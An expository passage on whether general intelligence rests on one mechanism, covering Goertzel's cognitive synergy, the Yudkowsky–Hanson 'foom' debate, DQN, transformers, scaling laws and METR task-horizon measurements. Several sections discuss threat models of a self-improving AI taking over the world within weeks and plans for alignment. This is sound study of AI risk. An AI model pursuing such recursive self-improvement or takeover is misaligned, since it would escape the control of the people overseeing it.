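Goertzel and Pennachin themselves warned that combining two good ideas, or two good programs, can produce a bad one. The problem gets worse as the number of parts grows. Goertzel and colleagues list nine main kinds of process in CogPrime, the mental architecture they have long intended to run on OpenCog and Hyperon. Nine processes form 36 pairs, and in a tightly integrated system a change to one process can disrupt any of the other eight.

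Webmind had already run into this sort of trouble, as it contained millions of independent software agents and the team found it difficult to tune. Novamente replaced them with a few hundred MindAgents, which made it about 1,000 times faster than Webmind and cut memory use by a factor of about 100. Better engineering can evidently reduce the time and memory needed to combine mechanisms, though these gains were in efficiency rather than intelligence.

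Goertzel's main reply is what he calls cognitive synergy. Each process on its own soon faces more possibilities than it can search. When it gets stuck, it can translate its unfinished problem into a form that another process can work on. This makes more work for the designers but reduces how much each process has to search. For example, a chain of inference might stall because it has too many possible next steps. Importance values can rule out most of them, program learning can look for a new pattern in the concepts involved, and concept formation can supply an idea that shortens the chain.

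This would be a worthwhile trade if it worked, and it answers the objection by addressing the size of the search, which defeated the Gödel machine. So far it is mainly a hypothesis. A direct test would be to switch off one process and measure how much worse the others became. The gene patterns do not provide such a test, because they show what the processes found together but not what each one contributed.

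Some recent evidence from outside Goertzel's group suggests that combinations help. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program without neural networks that solves the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by searching for short programs. It solved 13.33% of a public set of puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, better than either alone. But the pair formed an ensemble, which pools the answers of separate systems and is much closer to loose integration than to the kind Goertzel and Pennachin considered essential.

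### Is the shared network itself the single core?

Every process in Hyperon works through the Atomspace, so a supporter of the single-mechanism view might call the Atomspace the core and the processes details. Goertzel's own work lends this some support, since in 2021 he tried to describe the different kinds of memory, learning and reasoning in CogPrime within one mathematical framework.

The Atomspace is a poor candidate, however, because without processes for inference, attention and learning, it only stores information. Adding MeTTa does not help much. MeTTa can express any program that a computer can run, but so can Python, and that does not make Python the core of intelligence. Wang's logic is a better candidate because it includes rules for drawing conclusions.

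The Atomspace would come closer to being a single mechanism if it also contained a process that could write all the others. Goertzel and colleagues plan to write the first version of each process by hand and let Hyperon learn code that fills in the details. If learned code later replaced nearly everything the programmers wrote, the design would begin to resemble Schmidhuber's, in which a short initial program builds the rest. But Hyperon would still have started with many mechanisms, and its developers would need to show that a much smaller set could have produced the same result.

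## Yudkowsky, Hanson and how much one discovery could do

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the harshest attack on the single-mechanism view in Goertzel and Pennachin's volume. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), blamed AI's past failures mainly on the search for one essence of intelligence. Yet by 2008 he was arguing that a few deep discoveries could let a small project build an AI that overtook the rest of the world.

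### Physics envy

Physicists have repeatedly explained many different phenomena with a few equations. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years hoping for a similar discovery. One group of researchers would decide that brains are intelligent because they work in parallel, another that minds work by deduction. Each would build that one property into a program and expect the rest of intelligence to follow. He called this "physics envy" and thought it partly explained AI's history of overpromising.

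Physicists win Nobel Prizes by discovering an unknown bottom layer. AI researchers already know that their bottom layer is ones and zeros, but they don't know what to build out of it. Similarly, someone can know that a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing which atoms to use or where to put them.

Yudkowsky saw intelligence as a "supersystem" whose parts often serve one another. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the rest of the body and is not specialised for a task such as hunting. Losing the heart kills a person rather than just making them less efficient. Similarly, a program that lacks most of the parts might show no intelligence at all, however well the remaining parts work.

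He supported this with an argument from evolution. Natural selection spreads a new part of the brain only if it helps at once, alongside the parts that already exist. Our ancestors acquired many separate abilities for other reasons, and general intelligence appeared only when these happened to include the tools it needed. Selection also has no particular tendency to produce simple, general designs. Human intelligence should therefore depend on much older and rather untidy machinery.

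Nearly everyone must share this machinery. In Yudkowsky's example, an eye needs five independent genes and 20% of people carry each one, so only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. He concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba rather than what makes one person slightly cleverer than another.

This is a good reason to expect the human brain to be complicated, but a weaker reason to expect the same of AI. Yudkowsky granted that human designers can plan ahead and need not repeat evolution's route. He expected a successful AI to begin as a primitive general intelligence, though he warned that even a primitive mind might need a complicated design. His more practical worry was that designers would leave out something important by mistake. For example, they might omit face recognition from an early AI as a human peculiarity, even though evidence from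 brain injuries suggests that the same tissue helps people develop other kinds of visual expertise.

### Why nobody reused EURISKO

Yudkowsky thought physics envy also made researchers waste their successes. His example was EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for useful ideas, and could apply the same process to the heuristics themselves, an early and limited form of recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky considered its results unprecedented, though controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

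Almost nobody reused EURISKO's ideas. Even Lenat's next project, Cyc, apparently didn't use them. This surprised Yudkowsky because programmers normally keep anything that works, and self-improving heuristics could at least have tuned the settings of other programs. He thought researchers had treated EURISKO as a hypothesis about the essence of intelligence, so when it didn't produce a mind, they discarded the useful parts along with the hypothesis.

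He also offered a more mundane explanation, which would account for the neglect without any envy of physics. Lenat's source code was not open, and the design was far too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon, whereas a search tree or a small neural network works on its own.

### From many parts to about ten insights

Yudkowsky's emphasis later shifted. In *Say Not “Complexity”*, he recalls asking Marcello, who would later work with him on AI theory, how an AI might figure out a Rubik's Cube for itself. Marcello began to say that it would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another, and Yudkowsky objected that the word explained nothing. They later agreed to say "magic" whenever they could not explain a step, because that word at least reminded them of the gap. Yudkowsky was now warning against the opposite mistake, but this did not reverse his earlier view. He had already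 written in 2002 that complexity for its own sake was worse than useless.

In his 2008 post *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky was harder on the 2002 chapter, saying that it stayed too close to the human mind. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had suggested as much when the draft appeared, and Yudkowsky had replied that people could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, arguing that people suppose a flying machine needs feathers when they don't understand flight, and that understanding it lets them build one in almost any shape.

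Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story, which led him to the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Human intelligence and natural selection both qualify, although they work very differently. The idea gave him a short description of what intelligence does, but as AIXI had already shown, that does not guarantee a simple mechanism for doing it.

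By 2011 Yudkowsky was estimating how much remained to be discovered. In a live debate with the economist Robin Hanson, printed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he said there were probably "about ten more insights. Definitely not one." He also ruled out a thousand. His example of an insight of the size he meant came from Judea Pearl's work on causes and probabilities.

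Yudkowsky cited the cortex's 52 distinct areas on each side in both 2002 and 2011, but drew different conclusions from them. The 2002 chapter opens with them as a sign of how complicated intelligence is. In 2011 he said that the design "just doesn't really look all that complicated". He now stressed the small number of genes behind it and called the brain simpler than Windows Vista. He still rejected a single essence, but the "complex set of principles" of 2002 had become a list that a small group might hope to complete. He admitted that the figure of ten was largely intuitive.

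### The debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson, who taught at George Mason University, first debated Yudkowsky in late 2008 on the blog they shared. They argued about "foom", a sudden leap in which one AI improves itself, within weeks or even hours, until it far surpasses everyone else. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. According to a summary by Kaj Sotala in the same book, Hanson put the chance of such a leap from a hand-coded AI below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

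Yudkowsky's case depended on feedback. Suppose a bond of 100 dollars pays 10 dollars a year. An owner who spends the interest has received 500 dollars after 50 years. An owner who reinvests it at the same rate has about 11,700 dollars. In symbols, steady growth, $y = mt$, gives way to growth that feeds on itself:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

Here $y$ is the return, $t$ is time and $m$ is the rate. Human researchers can improve their tools and methods, but they can't redesign the brains that do the research. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking would be able to use each improvement to help make the next one.

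Yudkowsky used this equation to argue that a closed loop would probably either fizzle out or explode, though he did not expect it to describe a real AI. Nuclear chain reactions behave this way. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to two or three after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.0006, they become about 400,000. EURISKO had fizzled out because it improved some of its heuristics and then could find no more improvements. Yudkowsky thought people would have to improve an AI until it could keep improving by itself.

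Hanson doubted that any discovery about design could do so much. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small pieces that people can add separately), and he thought ability came mostly from content. He wrote that minds, "like cities, best improve gradually." New York, for instance, works well because people got a vast number of details right, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a new city that overtakes it.

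Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a large lead over others. Yudkowsky replied that this feedback loop was too weak, because Engelbart's tools made it easier to move text around but did not improve the brain that composed it. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance and becomes 50% better, the team improves by only 2.5%.

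They also drew different lessons from EURISKO. Hanson reported Lenat's conclusion as "architecture is overrated; AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". Lenat had therefore started Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge entered by hand. Hanson thought anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take its author's conclusion seriously.

Yudkowsky called nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He suggested testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than simple mathematics. Hanson answered that replacing all of a person's words would ruin their conversation too. This was a fair criticism of the test, though it didn't show that Cyc understood anything.

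After the 2011 debate, Hanson listed the evidence that Yudkowsky had offered for powerful undiscovered insights, and gave other explanations for it:

| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Language let people accumulate culture |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | People with low IQs can't either, and nobody thinks their brains have a different architecture |
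| People make systematic errors in reasoning | Greater accuracy costs time and energy, and the errors may seldom matter |
| People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others | Mating patterns or brain chemistry could produce the correlation |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, not a new kind of brain |

Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was still nowhere near enough for one project to beat the world. But Yudkowsky did not think of insights as separate multipliers. He said that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Likewise, a mind that lacks one essential part may achieve very little until somebody supplies it. His comparison with the heart relies on the same reasoning,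 which explains how he could believe both that a mind has many interdependent parts and that its abilities could leap suddenly.

Hanson accepted that brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a scanned brain, has a threshold, because a slightly wrong model may not work at all. He was more sceptical that a similar threshold separated humans from chimpanzees.

Neither side had much evidence. Yudkowsky relied heavily on a single case, the rise of humans. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, and preferred to reason with concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth. Yudkowsky objected that those cases all involved human minds of roughly fixed ability, and he expected that ability to change. Hanson's method is safer when the future resembles the past, but they disagreed about whether it would.

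### How intelligible is intelligence?

Yudkowsky told Hanson that whether compact insights exist and how soon people will find them are separate questions. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010), Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár looked for evidence on whether such insights exist and asked what would follow. Salamon and Rayhawk worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Kramár was a visiting fellow there.

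"How Intelligible Is Intelligence?" defines the intelligibility of intelligence as the degree to which efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles rather than a collection of special cases. The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought intelligibility was high. He said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", meaning a few great discoveries followed by engineering. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whose work Yudkowsky had relied on in 2002, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of specialized tools, which would make intelligibility low.

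Salamon and colleagues argued that this one unknown affects many forecasts at once:

| Question | High intelligibility | Low intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| How will human-level AI arrive? | Through a conceptual breakthrough | Through more hardware or many special tricks |
| How much warning will there be? | Little | More, because progress is gradual |
| How will neuroscience help? | Researchers will see why the brain works and build on the principle | Researchers will copy the brain's particular methods |
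| How fast will AI improve beyond human level? | Perhaps suddenly, because AIs will be much better than people at designing AI | Gradually |
| Can people prove that an AI is safe? | Perhaps, if its design is transparent enough | No, because it is too complicated |

The theoretical evidence they cite is mixed. Universal learners like Hutter's fit easily into 100 lines of Python, so at least some of the structure is simple, but these programs need infinite compute. The no-free-lunch theorems mean that a general learner depends on regularities in the world. Blum's speedup theorem suggests that nobody can predict certain physical processes faster than they unfold.

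They found more encouragement in animals. Evolution should be able to increase intelligence simply by adding more of the same brain tissue if intelligence follows from simple principles, but not if it is a collection of special tricks. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in several groups, including octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it was apparently not very hard to evolve from their flatworm-like common ancestor.

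Some of the evidence points the other way. Nervous systems may have been very unlikely to evolve, which people would never notice because only creatures with brains can ask about it. People see and navigate very well but struggle with long sums in their heads, which suggests that special abilities evolve more easily than general ones. Human culture has advanced through both broad ideas, such as the scientific method, and narrow ones, such as potato farming.

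Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence, which they called extremely preliminary, "weakly" favoured intelligibility, and so a fairly abrupt rise in AI's abilities. It is also doubtful that simple principles would lead to abrupt progress. If a fixed brain design improves as it grows, developers may be able to improve an AI gradually by adding hardware, which would give plenty of warning.

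### Two plans for safety

If general intelligence were easy to understand, there would be less warning before it was built, but proving an AI safe would be more feasible. Yudkowsky's 2008 plan reflected both the danger and the benefit. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insights to build an AI that changed itself haphazardly and ended up with values nobody had chosen. He wanted people with deep insight to build a "Friendly AI" first. They would have to understand it well enough to guarantee that its values would survive a billion changes to itself.

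Hanson recognized that this plan followed closely from the forecast. If one AI could take over the world within weeks, only its values would protect people, so they would need to be nearly certain of those values in advance. But he expected several competing projects and preferred ordinary safeguards. Developers would test for harm, carry insurance to pay for it, and share enough information that nobody got far ahead.

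*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a more recent version of Yudkowsky's position. On this view, AI abilities will jump sharply once AGI arrives, so people will have only one chance to get alignment right, that is, to make an AI's aims match what people want. The essay attributes the view to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, and says that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and the staff of the major AI companies do not share it. Byrnes's forecast of a quick step to superintelligence is similar.

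Yudkowsky recognised a difficulty with his plan. Even if intelligence rests on principles that people can understand, somebody may build a working AI before anyone understands them.

### Who predicted better?

In 2023 a reader went through the debate and scored the predictions that later events had tested:

| Question | Better prediction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | Leading AI systems had no need of its facts |
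| Would AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, slightly | AI was advancing quickly, though both men had been very uncertain |
| Would AI projects share what their systems had learned? | Hanson | Developers often reused trained networks for new tasks |
| Would improvements to one AI help others? | Hanson | Most projects had adopted similar designs |
| Would insight matter more than compute? | Hanson | Progress had depended on enormous increases in compute |
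| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? | Unclear | A Go program did without it, but language models depended on it |
| Will AI need a few big insights or many small ones? | Unclear | The answer depends on what counts as an insight |

The reader thought Hanson had done a little better overall. The largest miss was Yudkowsky's guess that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996.

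Other readers disputed many of the verdicts. Some sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, because companies mostly trained new models from scratch and could not simply transfer what one language model had learned to another. Others replied that developers could merge some networks, though usually only if the networks had started from the same point. On compute, one commenter asked whether researchers in 2008 would have gained more from a shipment of modern chips or from the papers on how to use them, and thought they could have made a lot of progress with the papers alone.

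Yudkowsky had claimed GPT-3, an early large language model, as a victory over Hanson, because it could write a working app without specific training for the task. He said he had argued that a fairly simple design would generalise across many fields. The reader searched the debate but found no clear statement of this. Another commenter compared such predictions to astrology, since people still disagreed about whether they had come true. The comparison is too harsh on the predictions about Cyc and compute, but it fits the argument about insights quite well.

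On the question they cared about most, both men had dismissed ideas that turned out to be important. Hanson wrote in 2008 that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Yudkowsky's list of ways to avoid understanding intelligence began with a plan to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural networks on it. Language models learned vast amounts of content, as Hanson thought an AI must, but from raw text by a general method, and with far more compute than Yudkowsky expected to need. Comparing the two men's predictions with these results could not settle whether one AI might suddenly become far more capable than all the others.

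### "Intelligible in principle"

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Soares, also of MIRI, in an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025) that intelligence is "intelligible in principle", even though companies now train AI systems without understanding how they work.

They begin with the poor record of people who declared something beyond explanation. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that living things involved a "vital principle" outside ordinary physics and chemistry. The example supports their view that people can understand intelligence, but it doesn't show that the explanation will be short. Life turned out to be chemistry, yet a cell contains thousands of different molecular parts.

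They also point out that largely the same genes let people chip handaxes and, much later, build nuclear reactors. This argument resembles Byrnes's from farming and rockets and has the same limit, because a brain with many parts can also be general.

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest evidence is that researchers have already answered some questions that once seemed purely philosophical. For example, Solomonoff's theory measures simplicity as the length of a program, which explains why the equations of electricity are simpler than "my neighbour is a witch; she did it", even though many people find the witch explanation simpler. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Deep Blue as an AI whose principles people understand completely, though it is a narrow system.

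They accept that a language model may never have a description that is both complete and short, since the same behaviour may arise in a thousand different places inside it. They compare this to a burning log. Nobody can predict which ember will fly off first, but people understand what fire is and can control it.

An AI that nobody could ever understand might still be deadly, so the book's main warning does not depend on whether intelligence is intelligible. Intelligibility matters to Yudkowsky and Soares chiefly because it would allow people to develop a mature science of intelligence after a halt to the race for superintelligence, and to use that science to solve alignment. They think humanity is nowhere near such a science, so the halt might have to last a very long time.

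## Large neural networks as a test of the single-mechanism view

Companies now train large neural networks that, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, they do not understand. These networks are the closest thing yet to a test of the single-mechanism view, because a fairly short training program can produce a model that writes essays, repairs software and proves theorems. Two people from the early AGI circle worked directly on such networks.

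### From the AGI circle to DeepMind and the transformer

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Hutter's supervision. A year later, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. The founders' stated aim was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This aim treats intelligence as one problem with a reusable solution, though that solution need not be compact.

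Łukasz Kaiser wrote the chapter "Program Search as a Path to Artificial General Intelligence" for Goertzel and Pennachin's volume while at RWTH Aachen University, where he received his doctorate in 2008. In it, he treated intelligence as the ability to find programs with specified properties. He hoped to build a practical search, based on logic and proofs, that could also improve itself, a plan similar to Schmidhuber's. Kaiser later helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It appeared ten years after the chapter and contains neither logic nor program search, so the two periods are linked more by people than by techniques.

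### One design for 49 Atari games

DeepMind became famous for an agent that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) described it in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The co-authors included Legg and Joel Veness, who had led the work on the first practical approximation of AIXI.

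Like AIXI, the Atari agent tries to collect as much reward as possible from an environment whose rules it doesn't know. But it makes no attempt to weigh up every possible program. It trains a neural network to estimate a single quantity, $Q$, which is the total future reward that each joystick action will lead to:

1. The network takes in the last four screen images and outputs a value of $Q$ for every available action.
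2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Now and then it takes a random one, which lets it discover new tactics.
3. It stores what happened, including any change in the score, in a memory of recent play.
4. It picks stored moments at random and adjusts the network so that each old estimate moves towards a better-informed one.

$$Q(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

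Here $s$ is the situation on the screen, $a$ is the action, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $s'$ is the next situation. The factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the agent is playing Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Its estimate for moving left is 2.0. It moves left and breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and its best estimate for the next screen is 1.5. The better-informed estimate for moving left is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the agent raises its old estimate a little.

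Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for all 49 games. They compared the agent with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In the last column of the table, 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the tester's score.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Agent | Agent relative to tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
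| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

The agent reached at least 75% of the tester's level in 29 games. It failed completely at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning the first points, so random exploration almost never produced a reward to learn from.

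This was the kind of result Voss had asked for in 2002, one engine that learns many tasks without new programming for each. But it was less general than it sounds, because the researchers used one method to train a new network from scratch for each of the 49 games. The network that mastered Breakout could not play Pong. Each network also needed about 38 days of playing time, roughly 450 times as much practice as the tester had.

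### How a transformer learns from text

Language models went further, because a single trained network could do many tasks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer, Kaiser and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translating between languages. Earlier networks such as the LSTM processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel.

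The text first goes through a program that splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token take in information from others. The network calculates a relevance score $s_i$ for each token $i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

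To interpret "it" in the sentence "The ferret crossed the road because it was hungry", a trained network might give "ferret" a score of 3 and "road" a score of 1. If we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new representation of "it" draws mostly on "ferret". The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers set by training rather than by a programmer.

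OpenAI and others then trained transformers on a simple task, predicting the next token. Given "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If "Paris" gets 0.25, the error, or loss, is $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits, which is also how much space a compressor using that probability would need to store the word. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. If "Paris" later gets 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit. The program repeats this over an enormous collection of text. To write something new, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

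Predicting text well takes more than grammar, because the next token may be the answer to a sum, the last line of a proof or the name of the murderer in a detective story. A model that can work these out will have a lower loss than one that can't. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict text and learned some arithmetic as a result. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues gave it a few worked examples of a task in its input, with no further training. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time. A model of the same design with about a thirteenth as many parameters got two-digit sums right only about half the time, so the improvement came from the extra size.

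### What scaling laws predict

Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, training data and compute while keeping its basic design. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much this will help. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this one:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

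$L$ is the average loss per token, computed this time with natural logarithms, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people do not write predictably. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

The first two rows of the table are real DeepMind models. The third is an imaginary model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data. Compute is roughly $6ND$ operations.

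| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.993 | 13.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.814 | 16.3% |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and used nearly the same compute, but it answered 67.5% of the questions on a broad academic exam, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. The third row takes 100 times the compute of the second and only halves the avoidable part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12. A later reanalysis of the same experiments produced somewhat different constants, so the exact loss figures are illustrative, but the shape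 of the curve is well established.

Companies could therefore predict, before paying for a bigger model, that it would have a lower loss. The law gave them a reason to spend that no early AGI project could offer an investor. However, the law doesn't predict which skills a lower loss will bring.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, he wrote, but general methods that could use more computation always overtook those programs in the end. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers feel they are making scientific progress when they build in their own knowledge.

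The blogger Scott Alexander applied the lesson to general intelligence in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He recalls that in the 2000s and 2010s serious researchers mocked the idea of "intelligence" as a substance that could do anything, comparing it to the belief that a car is made of horsepower and needs no pistons. OpenAI tried what Alexander calls the "giant blob of intelligence" strategy anyway, and it worked. As far as he knows, OpenAI used no insights from linguistics to build models that handle language almost perfectly.

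Alexander describes the lesson as favouring more compute and more training data. Sutton's essay was about computation and two families of method that can keep using more of it, search and learning. Sutton also called the content of minds "irredeemably complex". He wanted researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe that content and to build in only the methods that could find it. On this view, a compact learning method would produce a complex mind.

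The lesson counts against Cyc and against the hand-written rules in Voss's Aigo. It supports the single-mechanism view less than Alexander's account suggests, because generality alone was never enough. Wang's logic and Hawkins's sequence memory are general methods too, but nobody has shown that they improve steadily with a thousand times more compute. The transformer was also a clever human design, and it succeeded partly because it suited the available chips.

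### What the models could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

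METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's earlier figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

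Progress has also been uneven, which matters for a theory of general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can therefore use reinforcement learning. METR's new tasks included some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal adds that METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

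Ordinary work is harder for the models than tidy test tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the task length supported by OpenAI's data and 41 times the length supported by Google's.

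Some failures concern questions that are easy for people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions in families of four, each family consisting of a question and three close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and then tested 18 models, most of them newer. These are the results for the best five:

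| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one correct answer in 16 tries, four at each question in a family | 100% of families |
| All 16 answers correct | 85.8% of families on average |

If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text.

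This does not show that people are more reliable. In the human trials, each person answered each question they saw once. Kelly and colleagues found that 90.8% of those answers were correct, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether a person could get 16 right in a row. More interestingly, models that have helped to prove famous conjectures still miscount mugs, and a person with the same mathematical ability would not be expected to.

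Companies disagree about how much AI now speeds up its own development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI was taking over some parts of the work, with people still involved. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a co-author of the Atari paper, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant that AI helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors. Both statements can be true if AI does a lot of the work but the slowest human steps still limit the overall pace. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

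### The case that one mechanism was enough

The code for a large neural network can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published nanoGPT, a program that defines a transformer in about 300 lines, trains it in about 300 more, and can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2. By the measure used for Nielsen's estimate, 600 lines come to about 190,000 bits, far below the 125 million bits he allowed for the brain's share of the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. Nielsen had not expected anyone to write an artificial intelligence in a thousand lines. The code for the largest models is much longer, but much of the extra code spreads the work over thousands of chips.

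Researchers used to treat translation, summarising, programming and arithmetic as separate subjects, each with its own methods and conferences. A language model learns all of them through one training objective, predicting tokens, and can combine them, for example by explaining a French program in English. With small changes, the transformer also works on images, speech and protein structure. Mountcastle expected the cortex's repeated circuit to be similarly versatile.

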